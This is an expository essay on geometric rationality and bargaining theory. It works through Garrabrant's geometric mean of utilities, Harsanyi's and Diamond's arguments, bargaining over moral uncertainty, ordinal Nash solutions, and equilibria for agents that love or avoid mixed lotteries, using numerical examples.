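Garrabrant (2022), in *Geometric Rationality*, uses that name for a group of techniques that tend to maximise a geometric expectation, which is a weighted product in place of a weighted sum. Take several utility functions, none of them ever negative, with positive weights w₁, …, wₙ that add up to 1. Let a₁, …, aₙ be the expected utilities of a lottery L under these functions. Its value is then

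G(L) = a₁^w₁ · … · aₙ^wₙ.

The formula takes an ordinary average over outcomes within each goal and a geometric average, which multiplies, across goals. If it multiplied over outcomes too, the logarithm of the value would be an expected utility, and no mixture of two lotteries could have a higher value than both. Kelly betting, another technique on Garrabrant's list, is an example of this. It sizes bets to maximise the expected logarithm of wealth, so a Kelly bettor maximises expected utility with a logarithmic utility function.

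The worst-case form of G given earlier implies that G is concave in the probabilities, but a direct proof also shows when mixing helps. Let M be the mixture pA + (1−p)B, with 0 < p < 1. Let aᵢ, bᵢ and cᵢ be the expected utilities of A, B and M under function i, so cᵢ = paᵢ + (1−p)bᵢ.

1. If some cᵢ is 0, then aᵢ and bᵢ are 0 as well, and all three lotteries are worth 0. Otherwise, G(A)/G(M) is the geometric mean of the ratios aᵢ/cᵢ, so it is at most their weighted average, Σ wᵢaᵢ/cᵢ. The same holds for B.
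2. Multiply the inequality for A by p and the one for B by 1−p, and add them. The right-hand side becomes Σ wᵢ(paᵢ + (1−p)bᵢ)/cᵢ, which is Σ wᵢ, or 1.
3. Hence pG(A) + (1−p)G(B) ≤ G(M).

The value of a mixture of A and B equals the average of their values only if moving from A to B changes every expected utility by the same factor. Otherwise, the mixture is worth more than that average.

Nash bargaining maximises the product of the parties' gains over their disagreement points, the utilities they get without an agreement. If each utility function has its zero at the disagreement point, the lottery G ranks highest is Nash's solution. G also ranks all the other lotteries, whereas Nash's solution only picks one option from a menu.

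### A couple choosing a city

Garrabrant's main example is a married couple, Alice and Bob, who are deciding where to live for the rest of their lives. Alice prefers Atlanta and Bob prefers Boston. Bob may also get a job in California. He would like living there much more than in either city, and Alice would like it about as much as Boston. Garrabrant gives no utilities, but the following fit the example if Alice and Bob have equal weight.

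| | Atlanta | Boston | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Bob | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1 |
| Product | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.40 |

G is the square root of the product, so G and the product give the same ranking of lotteries. If California is impossible and the couple must simply name a city, they choose Boston.

Now suppose Bob has an 80 per cent chance of the job. They will go to California if he gets it, and they have to decide where to go if he doesn't.

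- With Atlanta as the fallback, Alice expects 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.52 and Bob expects 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.84. The product is 0.437.
- With Boston as the fallback, Alice expects 0.4 and Bob expects 0.92. The product is 0.368.

So they choose Atlanta. Mixing each city with the same chance of California has reversed their preference, which violates independence. Garrabrant thinks this is reasonable, because the chance of California already benefits Bob so much that it is fair to let Alice have the rest.

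The product quantifies this kind of fairness. When Alice expects a and Bob expects b, a small gain to Alice counts as much as a gain b/a times as large to Bob. This ratio is 1.5 in Boston and 2.3 in a lottery with an 80 per cent chance of California and Boston otherwise, so Alice's wishes count for more in the lottery than in Boston.

The couple would do better still with a lottery. Without California, if they go to Atlanta with probability q and to Boston otherwise, the product is (0.4 + 0.6q)(0.6 − 0.4q), which reaches its maximum of 0.282 at q = 5/12. With the 80 per cent chance of the job, the ideal probability of Atlanta is 7/24, or about 29 per cent. The offer fails only 20 per cent of the time, so with these numbers the couple should turn down the job to go to Atlanta in about 11 per cent of the cases where Bob gets it, whereas Garrabrant takes it as clear that they would accept.

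A defender of expected utility can reply that the outcomes are described too coarsely. Going to Atlanta after the job fell through may be a different outcome from going there when there was never a job. If the job offer is part of the outcome, a utility function can rank Atlanta above Boston in one case and below it in the other without violating independence.

This works for any one chance of the job but not for all of them. Let c be the chance, and let U be any utility function over the enlarged outcomes. The two plans differ only if the offer fails, so the expected utility of the Atlanta plan exceeds that of the Boston plan by

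(1−c) × (U(Atlanta, no offer) − U(Boston, no offer)).

This difference has the same sign for every c below 1, but the couple's preference changes with c. The product is 0.2 + 0.68c − 0.48c² for the Atlanta plan and 0.24 + 0.16c for the Boston plan, and the two are equal at c = 1/12, or about 8.3 per cent. The couple prefer Boston as the fallback when c is below 1/12 and Atlanta when it is above, so no single U fits both preferences.

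One could go further and include the size of the lost chance in the outcome. But if an outcome can include a description of the lottery that led to it, the independence axiom no longer rules out any ranking of lotteries.

A more practical objection is that Bob could compensate Alice. *The Geometric Importance of Side Payments* has Alice and Bob divide a pile of tokens that each can exchange for dollars at a different rate. Suppose there are 100 tokens, worth $1 each to Alice and $3 each to Bob. The product of their dollars is highest if each takes 50 tokens, which gives Alice $50 and Bob $150. Both would be better off if Bob took all the tokens and paid Alice $100. If such payments are possible, the product is highest when Bob takes all the tokens and each ends up with $150, so maximising the product also maximises the total. Garrabrant accepts that a couple who can transfer utility at a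 fixed rate should maximise the sum of their utilities, but he assumes that the choice of a home is too large for such transfers.

### From the average to the minimum

The geometric mean belongs to a family of averages, the power means:

Mᵣ = (w₁a₁^r + … + wₙaₙ^r)^(1/r).

With r = 1 this is the arithmetic average. As r approaches 0 it approaches the geometric mean, and as r falls towards minus infinity it approaches the minimum. Every member with r of 1 or less is concave in the probabilities. For the couple without California, four of them give these results:

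| Average | Atlanta | Boston | Best chance of Atlanta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic (r = 1) | 0.60 | 0.50 | 100% |
| Geometric (r = 0) | 0.45 | 0.49 | 42% |
| Harmonic (r = −1) | 0.33 | 0.48 | 31% |
| Minimum | 0.20 | 0.40 | 20% |

The arithmetic average chooses Atlanta because Alice gains 0.6 from it and Bob loses only 0.4. The geometric mean compares ratios, so it ranks Boston above Atlanta, because Boston is three times as good for Bob while Atlanta is only two and a half times as good for Alice. The minimum rule maximizes the expected value of whoever is worse off, so it gives Atlanta a one in five chance, at which both expect 0.52. A little concavity is not enough to produce a compromise here, since the couple still goes to Atlanta for certain at any r above about 0.75.

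All the values in the table depend on the scales of the two utility functions. The best chance of Atlanta also depends on them, except under the geometric mean. If we multiply Bob's utilities by 1,000, the arithmetic average favours Boston, because the utilities sum to 600.4 for Boston and 201 for Atlanta. If we divide them by 1,000, Bob's utility is always the lower of the two, so the minimum rule chooses Boston. Under the geometric mean, the best chance of Atlanta stays at 5/12, because multiplying one function by k multiplies G by k^wᵢ for every lottery, which doesn't change the ranking.

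Preferences do not fix the zero or the scale of a utility function. In *Utilitarianism Meets Egalitarianism*, Garrabrant (2022) imagines choosing behind a veil of ignorance, without knowing which person one is. A utilitarian maximises the average expected utility over the people one might be, and needs a weight and a scale for each person. An egalitarian, in his sense, maximises the lowest expected utility, and needs a zero and a scale for each person. Garrabrant has some idea how to find the weights and zeros, but at first none for the scales. Maximising the geometric mean of the expected utilities requires only weights and zeros.

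He also proves that, for any weights and zeros that allow everyone a positive expected utility, there are scales on which the utilitarian and the egalitarian agree:

1. Find the lottery with the highest G, and rescale each utility function so that its expected utility there is 1.
2. Suppose some other lottery had a weighted average above 1. Near 1, the logarithm rises at the same rate as the number itself, so mixing in a little of that lottery would raise the average logarithm, and with it G. But G is already at its highest.
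3. So no lottery has an average above 1. The minimum never exceeds the average, so no lottery has a minimum above 1 either. The lottery with the highest G is therefore best by both standards.

For the couple without California, the best lottery gives Alice an expected utility of 0.65 and Bob about 0.433. If we divide each person's utilities by these numbers, Atlanta and Boston both have an average of exactly 1. The utilitarian is then indifferent between all lotteries over the two cities, while the egalitarian accepts only the 5/12 lottery. Garrabrant first overstated the theorem's uniqueness result and later corrected it. The expected utilities are unique if everyone must end up with the same amount, but not if the only requirement is that the lowest be as high as possible.

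This reconciliation is weaker than it sounds, because it derives the scales for Alice's and Bob's utilities from the chosen compromise. In the example, a unit of Alice's original utility counts for two-thirds of a unit of Bob's. If the couple can also have California for certain, the same procedure makes it count for four-thirds. A utilitarian who has evidence about how strongly Alice and Bob feel would not double Alice's weight just because a third option became available.

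### Where the zero goes

The geometric mean is free of the scale but depends heavily on the zero. For the couple without California, moving it changes the answer as follows:

- If all of Bob's utilities are 1 higher, the best plan is Atlanta for certain.
- If they are 0.2 lower, so that Atlanta is worth 0 to him, the best chance of Atlanta is 1/6.
- If each person's less preferred city is worth 0 to them, it is 1/2.

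The closer someone's utility is to zero, the larger a given gain is in proportion, so the more it counts. For the same reason, a party that loses little if talks fail is in a strong bargaining position. Garrabrant suggests setting each person's zero at their utility in some default world that everyone can at least match, but he does not say how to find that world.

The zero also limits Garrabrant's claim that geometric merging resists utility monsters. Robert Nozick invented the utility monster as an objection to utilitarianism. Chappell's *Negative Utility Monsters* describes it as so much more efficient than other people at turning resources into wellbeing that a utilitarian would have to sacrifice everyone else to it. Garrabrant's version is Cookie Monster, who gets a "bazillion" utility from every cookie. He adds Oscar the Grouch as a monster for egalitarians. Oscar's utility never rises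 above a bazillionth, so he is always the worst off and the minimum rule would direct almost all resources to him.

The geometric mean keeps either monster from dominating. If Cookie Monster and one other person have equal weight, and each person's utility is proportional to their share of the cookies, maximizing the geometric mean gives each of them half, however large the bazillion is. If Cookie Monster has weight w instead, he gets a fraction w of the cookies.

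A monster that can't gain anything by exaggerating how much it cares can still gain a lot by exaggerating how well it would do without an agreement, because that sets the zero from which its gains are measured. If Bob can establish that he would have 0.59 without an agreement, his gain from Boston is only 0.01, and almost any chance of Atlanta would leave him worse off than no agreement. The best lottery is then Boston for certain.

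Ignoring scale may not always be a virtue, either. Chappell imagines a utility monster that starts out in massive suffering, and suggests that our intuitions about who should get the resources may then reverse. If the monster suffers a thousand times as much as anyone else, a rule that cancels that factor leaves out something that matters.

### Merging more than once

Garrabrant's other main claim is that geometric merging can be repeated. Nash bargaining takes utility functions and returns a choice, which can't be used as an input to further bargaining. The geometric mean instead takes non-negative value functions that are concave in the probabilities and returns another function of the same kind. The result is concave because the geometric mean is increasing in each of its inputs and concave in them.

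If the couple, with weight ⅔, merges with a neighbour who has weight ⅓ and expected utility c, the result is

(√(ab))^⅔ · c^⅓ = a^⅓ · b^⅓ · c^⅓,

the same as if all three had merged at once. This requires the couple's zero to stay where it was. If the couple bargains as a unit and subtracts what it could achieve without the neighbour, the first factor becomes (√(ab) − d)^⅔, and the order of merging can affect the result.

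A geometric mean can also merge infinitely many goals, because it doesn't depend on their scales. Suppose the weights are ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on, and the scale of the nth goal is 4ⁿ. The odd-numbered goals value X twice as much as Y, and the even-numbered ones value Y twice as much as X. If we add the weighted goals one at a time, the lead of X over Y is 2, −2, 6, −10 and so on, and it never settles. In a geometric mean the scales cancel, and X is worth about 1.26 times as much as Y.

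### Harsanyi, Diamond and the coin

The economist John Harsanyi gave the best-known argument for adding in 1955, in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*. Suppose that every member of a society obeys the axioms of expected utility, and that society's own preferences do so too. Suppose also that society is indifferent between two lotteries whenever all its members are. Then society's utility function is a weighted sum of theirs. The core of the argument is short:

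1. Society's value for a lottery depends only on the members' expected utilities, since two lotteries with the same expected utilities are equally good for everyone.
2. Mixing two lotteries averages the members' expected utilities. By independence, it averages society's values as well.
3. A function that turns averages into averages is linear, so society's value is a weighted sum of the members' expected utilities plus a constant.

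If the group must also prefer any lottery that is better for someone and worse for nobody, all the weights can be positive. The geometric mean meets this condition as long as everyone's expected utility is positive. The only one of Harsanyi's assumptions it drops is independence for the group, and each member's preferences still satisfy independence.

Diamond (1967), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility*, argued against that assumption with an example that Epstein and Segal (1992) retell in *Quadratic Social Welfare Functions*. A government has one indivisible good and two identical citizens, A and B. It can give the good to A or toss a coin for it. If the government is indifferent between giving the good to A and giving it to B, independence implies that it is also indifferent between giving it to A and tossing the coin. Many people think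 the coin toss is better because it gives both citizens a fair chance.

The geometric mean also ranks a fair coin highest. If the good is worth 1 and A gets it with probability p, the value is √(p(1−p)), the half-circle from the first section, which peaks at p = 1/2.

The natural reply is that the loser of the coin toss gets nothing. Exactly one citizen ends up with the good under every policy, so tossing a coin doesn't make the result more equal. This points to a limitation of G. If a coin toss decides which citizen gets the good, each has an even chance and G is 0.5. The same is true if the toss decides whether both citizens or neither get the good, but the citizens always end up equal only in this second case.

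Someone who cares about equal results can multiply utilities within each outcome and then average, which gives E[√(u₁u₂)]. But this is an expected utility, so it never ranks a lottery strictly above all its possible outcomes. It gives Diamond's coin a value of 0, and it selects Boston for Alice and Bob. Therefore only a concern for people's chances, not a concern for equal results, provides a reason to give up independence. The two sides disagree about whether chances are worth anything to a person who ends up with nothing.

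A lottery can prevent corruption as well as being fair. After a shipwreck in 1841, a sailor named Holmes helped throw passengers out of an overloaded longboat. The judge at his trial said that the victims should have been chosen by lot, partly because nothing else could guard against partiality. An expected-utility maximiser can accept that argument, because a lottery that prevents corruption leads to better outcomes. Part of the appeal of Diamond's coin may come from such cases.

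Harsanyi replied in 1975 that even if randomness had moral value, nature already supplies plenty of it. He asked why a "bureaucratic lottery" should be fairer than the "great biological lottery" that gives people their talents. If lotteries were good in themselves, he argued, redistributing everyone's genes at random might be an improvement, which hardly anyone believes. Epstein and Segal answer that a preference for randomising applies only where society is indifferent between the options. Viewed from before anyone's birth, the biological lottery was already fair, and holding another need not improve on it. This answer assumes that a past draw still counts, which raises a question about consistency over time.

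Epstein and Segal also ask what should replace independence. They keep continuity and the condition that society prefers what is better for someone and worse for nobody, and they add two axioms:

- Mixture symmetry: if A ∼ B, then pA + (1−p)B ∼ (1−p)A + pB.
- Randomisation preference: if A ∼ B, and some member strictly prefers A while another strictly prefers B, then ½A + ½B is strictly better than A.

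They prove that society's value function must then be a quadratic function of the members' expected utilities, strictly increasing and strictly quasi-concave. One family of such functions treats everyone alike. For two people with expected utilities a and b it is

λ(a² + b²) + 2ab, with λ from 0 up to 1.

At λ = 0, this ranks lotteries as the Nash product does. At the excluded limit λ = 1, it equals (a + b)² and ranks them as the sum does. Raising λ from 0 towards 1 is therefore another way to move from the geometric mean to the arithmetic average.

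With three people the product is cubic, and the geometric mean can violate mixture symmetry. Suppose A gives three people expected utilities of 4, 1 and 1, and B gives them 1, 2 and 2. Both products are 4. A mixture with ⅔ on A has a product of about 5.33, while one with ⅔ on B has about 5.56, but mixture symmetry requires the two to be equal. So the axioms for a fair coin toss between two people do not single out Garrabrant's rule for larger groups.

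One can also defend Harsanyi by saying that a rule for dividing things fairly is not a preference, so the axioms of rational preference do not apply to it. Someone who argues this way can accept the rule and object only to calling it rational. But Garrabrant also wants to apply the rule to the conflicting wants of one person, who certainly has preferences.

### Moral theories as bargainers

One person can also find several moral theories credible. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, treat these theories as parties to a negotiation. They use the weighted Nash product, with the person's credence in each theory as its weight. The standard alternative, maximising expected choiceworthiness, averages how good each option is according to each theory. Unlike the Nash product, it requires a common scale for theories that may have nothing in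 common.

Bargaining between moral theories still needs a disagreement point, and the analogy with people is weak here because nothing actually happens if moral theories fail to agree. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider several candidates, including doing nothing and the worst available result according to each theory. If there are two options, each theory ranks a different one first, and the disagreement point is the worst result for each, then the best lottery selects each theory's top-ranked option with a probability equal to the credence in that theory, so a person who is 75 per cent confident in one theory follows it with a probability of 75 per cent.

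A good compromise option makes the lottery unnecessary. Suppose one option is worth 1 according to the first theory and 0 according to the second, another is worth 0 and 1, and a third is worth 0.7 according to both. With zero as the disagreement point, the third option is best for any credence in the first theory from 0.3 to 0.7.

The approach seems to explain why people like to divide their donations. In one of the paper's examples, James has a fixed budget and is unsure between a theory that favours fighting poverty and one that favours animal welfare. Each theory's value is proportional to the money spent on its cause. If he averages the theories, he should give everything to one cause unless the two tie. If he uses the Nash product, he should divide the money in proportion to his credences.

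However, the Nash product is just as high if James draws lots, with the same proportions as odds, to decide which cause gets the whole budget. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt doubt that people who want to divide their donations would be just as happy with that, which is a version of the loser's complaint about Diamond's coin. They conclude that the product is cautious in the wrong way, because it can rate an option that every theory expects to turn out either extremely well or extremely badly as highly as one that every theory considers safe.

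The approach does better on fanaticism, in which a theory with very little credence determines a decision because the stakes would be enormous if it were true. About 10¹⁹ insects are alive at any time, so someone who averages moral theories might devote their life to insects even if they were almost certain that insects feel nothing. Multiplying a theory's stakes by a constant doesn't change which option has the highest Nash product. If the disagreement point is the worst result for each theory, a theory with a credence of 1 per cent gets 1 per cent of the probability in the chosen lottery.

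This protection also depends on where the zero is set. Suppose that, according to the theory with 99 per cent credence, disagreement would be a disaster, more than 99 times as far below the worse option as that option is below the better one. Suppose also that, according to the other theory, disagreement is no worse than the option it ranks lower. The product is then highest when the 1 per cent theory's preferred option is certain, because the 99 per cent theory assigns the two options values that differ trivially compared with the disaster.

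Another problem arises when a person makes several decisions. Jenny can kill one person or let two die, and she can give $1 million to reduce the risk of human extinction or to help homeless people. She divides her credence equally between a utilitarian theory and common-sense morality, which value the combinations of choices as follows.

| | Utilitarian theory | Common-sense morality |
|---|---|---|
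| Kill one, reduce extinction risk | 10 | −10 |
| Let two die, reduce extinction risk | 9 | 9 |
| Kill one, help the homeless | −9 | −9 |
| Let two die, help the homeless | −10 | 10 |

If Jenny treats the decisions separately, with the worst result for each theory as the disagreement point, she maximizes the Nash product by tossing a fair coin for each, which has an expected value of 0 according to both theories. If she treats them as one decision, she maximizes it by letting the two die and reducing the risk of extinction, which is worth 9 according to both. She then follows each theory on the question that is more important according to that theory. So it is much worse to apply the rule one decision at a time, but nobody can make every decision of their life at once. Averaging recommends the same choices either way when the two questions are separable according to both theories.

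Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively conclude that bargaining is inferior to at least one version of averaging. They think the most plausible reason to disagree is that bargaining resists fanaticism. They do not count bargaining's violation of independence against it, since any rule that truly differs from averaging must violate one of the expected-utility axioms.

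## What happens when such agents bargain or play games?

Given any two agreements, two parties with concave value functions can always find a lottery that each values at least as highly as the average of the values they assign to the two agreements. Games between such players always have an equilibrium. The equilibrium result needs only quasi-concavity, but the bargaining result also depends on the numbers assigned to the lotteries, so bargaining needs a different rule if we know only how the parties rank lotteries.

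### Half the good

Garrabrant argues for concavity on the grounds that an agent can merge with others if a 50 per cent chance of what it wants gives it at least half the good. To show this mathematically, suppose two parties have concave value functions V₁ and V₂ and could agree on either of two lotteries, A and B.

1. They could also agree on the mixture M = pA + (1−p)B.
2. By concavity, V₁(M) ≥ pV₁(A) + (1−p)V₁(B), and the same holds for V₂.
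3. M therefore matches or beats the weighted average of the two pairs of values, for both parties at once.

If two parties have concave value functions, and A is worth 4 to the first and 1 to the second while B is worth 1 and 4, a coin toss between A and B is worth at least 2.5 to each. With disagreement worth 0 to both, the coin toss raises the Nash product from 4 to at least 6.25. A coin toss between any two agreements with different pairs of values but the same positive product also has a higher product than either, so two such agreements can never tie for the highest product. Ties are possible without concavity. If the parties value a lottery that gives X with probability p and Y otherwise at 2^p and 2^(1−p), the product is 2 for every p, and Nash's rule doesn't single out any of these lotteries.

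The trouble with "half" is that an agent's ranking of lotteries doesn't determine it. Suppose there are only two outcomes, X and Y, and the agent wants X. If p is the chance of X, the value functions √p, p and p² all rank lotteries the same way, because each rises with p. But only the function p values a fair coin between X and Y at half the value of X. The three functions also lead to different bargains with a second party who values the lottery at 1−p.

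| Value function | Value of a fair coin | Chance of X with the highest product |
|---|---|---|
| √p | 0.71 | 1/3 |
| p | 0.50 | 1/2 |
| p² | 0.25 | 2/3 |

An agent described by p² seems to fail Garrabrant's test, yet it makes the same choices as one that passes. Requiring concavity rules out p² but leaves both √p and p, which lead to different bargains. *An Ordinal Bargaining Solution with Fixed-Point Property* gives a similar example, in which taking the square root of a risk-loving player's utility doesn't change his ranking of the outcomes but moves Nash's solution to an equal split of 50 each. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each party the same fraction of the most it could get, moves to the same split.

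### Looking for a yardstick

A third outcome can help define "half the good". Let X be $100, Y be $0 and Z be $50. If half the good means half the money, the test is whether the coin flip is at least as good as $50. A risk-averse person with u(x) = √x fails, because she would accept $25 in place of the flip. But she maximises expected utility, so her value function is linear in the probabilities and the three-step argument applies to her. Money is therefore the wrong measure of a capacity to compromise.

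Measuring lotteries by chances of the best outcome looks more promising. If the agent finds a lottery exactly as good as a chance p of the best outcome and the worst otherwise, the lottery's score is p. A fair coin between the best and worst outcomes then scores 0.5 by definition, so the test has to use other prizes. The test is whether a half chance of a lottery L, with the worst outcome otherwise, scores at least half as much as L.

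This test depends only on choices, but it does not identify which agents have concave value functions. Bob, the mixture-averse agent who values money linearly and squares probabilities, passes it exactly. Halving the chance of L divides its value by four, and the equivalent chance of $100 is proportional to the square root of that value, so it halves. The agent that made the Allais choices by valuing each lottery at the lower of two expected utilities has a concave V but fails. It finds $1 million as good as a 95 per cent chance of $5 million, but a half chance of $1 million only as good as a 33 per cent chance of $5 million, when passing would require 47.5 per cent.

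So Garrabrant's slogan is less precise than his mathematics. The three-step argument works only if there is a scale on which every mixture, including those without the worst outcome, is worth at least the average of its parts. An agent's preferences determine whether such a scale exists, but its choices do not identify a unique one.

Some of the argument still holds if the parties' value functions are only quasi-concave. If two agreements each give both parties an acceptable minimum, so does any mixture of them. If both parties are indifferent between A and B, tossing a coin to choose between them cannot leave either worse off. But quasi-concavity doesn't determine how far above the minimum a mixture will be, and it allows ties in the Nash product. For example, if the parties' values are 2^p and 2^(1−p), where p is the probability of A, the product is 2 for every p.

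Suppose Bob is mixture-averse. He finds a sure $25 and a coin flip between $0 and $100 equally good, but likes a mixture of the two less than either. He and a business partner with the same preferences can choose between two contracts. One gives Bob the sure $25 and the partner the coin flip, and the other reverses their roles. Both would refuse to toss a coin to choose between the contracts, because the toss would give each of them the mixture they dislike. Rescaling their value functions would not change this.

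### Bargaining by risking a breakdown

Safra and Samet (2004), in *An ordinal solution to bargaining problems with many players*, recount Lloyd Shapley's finding that no reasonable bargaining rule for two parties can use rankings alone. An example shows why. If the parties are choosing a chance p of X, which one values at p and the other at 1−p, their values a and b always add up to 1. Replacing a by √a and b by 1 − √(1−b) changes neither party's ranking, and the new values still add up to 1.

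A rule that depends only on the attainable pairs of values must select the same pair as before, because those pairs have not changed. If the rule also depends only on rankings, it must select the same p. But the values at p have changed from (p, 1−p) to (√p, 1−√p), and these are equal only when p is 0 or 1. An efficient rule that meets both conditions must therefore give one party everything. Shapley found a symmetric and efficient rule of this kind for three parties, which Safra and Samet extend to larger groups.

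Two parties need more information, and their attitudes to a breakdown in the talks can supply it. Rubinstein, Thomson and Safra (1992), in *On the Interpretation of the Nash Bargaining Solution and Its Extension*, use the parties' preferences over lotteries that may end in disagreement, D. Let px be the lottery that gives agreement x with probability p and D otherwise. An agreement y is an ordinal Nash solution if, for every x and every p,

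- whenever party 1 strictly prefers px to y, party 2 finds py at least as good as x;
- whenever party 2 strictly prefers px to y, party 1 finds py at least as good as x.

One party may threaten to hold out for x even though the talks could collapse. The agreement y is stable if the other party would rather hold out for y at the same risk than accept x. The definition doesn't involve utilities, so the choice between √p, p and p² cannot affect it.

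For expected-utility maximisers it gives the same answer as Nash's product. Set the utility of D to 0 for both.

1. Party 1 prefers px to y when p is greater than u₁(y)/u₁(x).
2. Party 2 is willing to hold out for y when p is at least u₂(x)/u₂(y).
3. The second condition follows from the first for every p exactly when u₁(y)/u₁(x) ≥ u₂(x)/u₂(y), which means u₁(y)u₂(y) ≥ u₁(x)u₂(x).

This proof uses only one fact about probabilities, that px is worth p times as much as x. Many concave value functions also have this property. If V is the lowest of several expected utilities, or their geometric mean, and every utility function gives D the value 0, then V(px) = pV(x). The ordinal Nash solution then maximises the product of V₁ and V₂. It counts a merged agent as one party, so if a couple with equal weights merge before they bargain with a neighbour, the neighbour's gains get twice the weight of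 either of theirs.

Mixture-averse Bob can be included as well, because the square root of his value has the required property. Suppose he and Carol, who cares only about her expected payoff, are dividing $100 and get nothing if the talks fail. An equal split is unstable because Carol would accept a 15 per cent risk of breakdown to demand $60, since an 85 per cent chance of $60 is worth $51 to her. If Bob holds out for $50 at the same risk, his 85 per cent chance is worth only 0.85² × 50, or about $36, so he would rather accept the remaining $40. The solution maximises Carol's share times the square root of Bob's, which gives her $66.67 and him $33.33. Bob gets a third less than an equal share because he dislikes risk, even though his utility is linear in money.

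*The ordinal Nash social welfare function* (Hanany 2008) uses the same measure to rank social states for a whole group. It assumes that everyone has the same worst state and compares the risks of ending up there that people would accept in exchange for a better position. The Nash product can then be interpreted in terms of people's choices, but only if they agree on which state is worst.

### When the bargain does not exist

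In *A cardinal characterization of the Rubinstein-Safra-Thomson axiomatic bargaining theory*, Grant and Kajii (1995) object that the original theory's assumptions essentially exclude any rank-dependent or betweenness preferences that can explain the Allais paradox and similar choices. They extend the theory to preferences with what they call a disagreement linear representation, a class that includes some rank-dependent preferences.

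Outside that class, an ordinal Nash solution may not exist. Replace Bob with Dan, who also values money linearly but is much more attached to certainty. He treats every probability up to 99 per cent as if it were half as large, and the weight then rises in a straight line to 1. Near certainty, each percentage point of risk therefore costs Dan 50.5 times as much as it would cost a person who weights probabilities normally. No division of the $100 with Carol is stable:

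1. If Dan gets more than $1.94, Carol can demand slightly more at a risk of breakdown that she would accept and Dan would not.
2. If Dan gets less than $1.94, he can do the same to Carol.
3. If he gets exactly $1.94, he can demand $50 with a 30 per cent chance of success, which he values at $7.50. Carol values a 30 per cent chance of her $98.06 at about $29, so she would give in and take the other $50.

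Dan is timid about small risks and bold about large ones, and the solution has to withstand both kinds of threat. For the general problem, *Existence and Uniqueness of Ordinal Nash Outcomes* (Hanany and Safra, 2000) gives necessary and sufficient conditions for a solution to exist and for it to be unique, using a new construction called induced utilities.

One alternative is to consider only small risks. In Burgos, Grant and Kajii's *Bargaining and boldness*, the parties take turns making offers, and the talks may break down. As the risk of breakdown shrinks towards zero, the outcome approaches one where the parties are equally "marginally bold", meaning equally willing to risk disagreement for a small improvement. With smooth preferences, every ordinal Nash solution has this property. Risk-averse rank-dependent bargainers also always have a unique outcome with this property. It maximises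 a Nash product in which each party's weight depends on how much that party values the last bit of certainty. For Carol and Dan, the weights are 1 and 1/50.5, which gives Dan $1.94. Rounding off the kink in his weighting at 99 per cent would not change this.

An expected-utility maximiser who valued money at x^(1/50.5) would get the same $1.94. Volij's *A Remark on Bargaining and Non-Expected Utility* (2002) shows more generally that if two parties make alternating offers under a risk of breakdown and stick to their plans, their behaviour doesn't reveal whether they maximise expected utility. So an unusual attitude to probabilities may affect how much each party gets, but be indistinguishable from ordinary risk aversion in how they bargain.

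However, caution about probabilities does not always weaken a bargainer. *The effect of decision weights in bargaining problems* (2003) distinguishes it from caution due to the curvature of u, and finds that the two can have opposite effects. In a large class of problems, a party does better under the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule if its opponent has more caution from curvature and less about probabilities. Suppose the parties choose a probability p of getting X rather than Y. If their values are p and 1−p, the rule selects p = 0.5. If the second party squares probabilities, its value is (1−p)² and the rule selects p ≈ 0.38, so the second party gains. But the second party ranks lotteries over X and Y the same way in both cases. Only its choices involving other outcomes could show that it squares probabilities, so the rule depends on information that this ranking does not contain.

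### Why mixture lovers have an equilibrium

In a game, the players choose separately, and each player's result depends on what the others do. A mixed strategy is a choice made at random with odds the player sets. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of strategies, mixed or not, in which each is a best reply to the others. John Nash proved that every game with finitely many players and strategies has an equilibrium if the players maximise expected utility. An equilibrium also exists if the players' value functions over lotteries are only quasi-concave and continuous. Here is the argument for two players, Rose and Colin.

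1. Fix Colin's odds. Mixing two of Rose's strategies then mixes the two lotteries over outcomes that they lead to.
2. If both strategies are best replies, quasi-concavity makes their mixture at least as good as the worse of them. It is therefore also a best reply, and the set of best replies is convex.
3. By continuity, if Colin's odds converge and Rose has a best reply at each step, any limit of those replies is a best reply to the limit of his odds.
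4. The same holds for Colin. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem then supplies a pair of strategies that are best replies to each other.

Crawford (1990), in *Equilibrium without Independence*, notes that this extension was well known and that John von Neumann's original theorem for two-person zero-sum games assumed only quasi-concavity. The extension covers every continuous concave V.

Concavity can also give players a positive reason to randomise. Suppose Rose and Colin each show heads or tails. Rose wins $4 from Colin if both show heads, $1 if both show tails, and nothing otherwise. She values a lottery at the lower of its expected utilities under two utility functions. The first assigns 1 to any win, and the second assigns ½ to $1 and 2 to $4. Both assign 0 to no win. Colin cares only about whether he loses, not how much.

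In equilibrium, Rose tosses a fair coin and Colin shows heads a third of the time. Rose then wins $4 with probability 1/6 and $1 with probability 1/3, which is worth 1/2 under both functions. This is strictly better for her than always showing the same side. Always showing heads would win her $4 a third of the time, worth 1/3 under the first function, and always showing tails would win her $1 two-thirds of the time, worth 1/3 under the second. Colin loses half the time whatever he does, so he has no reason to change his odds.

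An expected-utility maximiser in Rose's place would have been indifferent, and so would have had no reason to use the right odds. This is a familiar puzzle about mixed strategies. Rose does have a reason, but it disappears if she can toss again after seeing the result, so Crawford assumes that players can commit to the outcome of their randomisation.

An observer could not tell from Rose's odds alone that she likes mixtures. An expected-utility maximiser who valued the two prizes at 0.75 and 1.5, the averages of the values Rose's two functions give them, would find heads and tails equally good and could use the same odds. Crawford proves more generally that, when preferences are smooth, every Nash equilibrium remains an equilibrium if each player instead maximises expected utility with the local utility at that equilibrium.

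### Matching pennies without an equilibrium

Mixture-averse players can lack an equilibrium even in a simple game. They do have one in ordinary matching pennies, where Rose wins the same amount for two heads as for two tails. If both players show heads half the time, Rose wins half the time and neither player can change her chances by playing differently, so this is an equilibrium whatever they think of mixtures.

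Now the prizes are $4 and $1 again, and both players share Bob's attitude to risk. They always prefer more money and a better chance of getting it.

1. If Colin is certain to show heads, Rose shows heads. Colin then prefers tails, Rose switches to tails, and Colin goes back to heads. So there is no equilibrium in which either player's choice is certain.
2. In any other equilibrium, both players would have to randomise. But a mixture-averse Rose never finds a mixture of two different lotteries to be a best reply.

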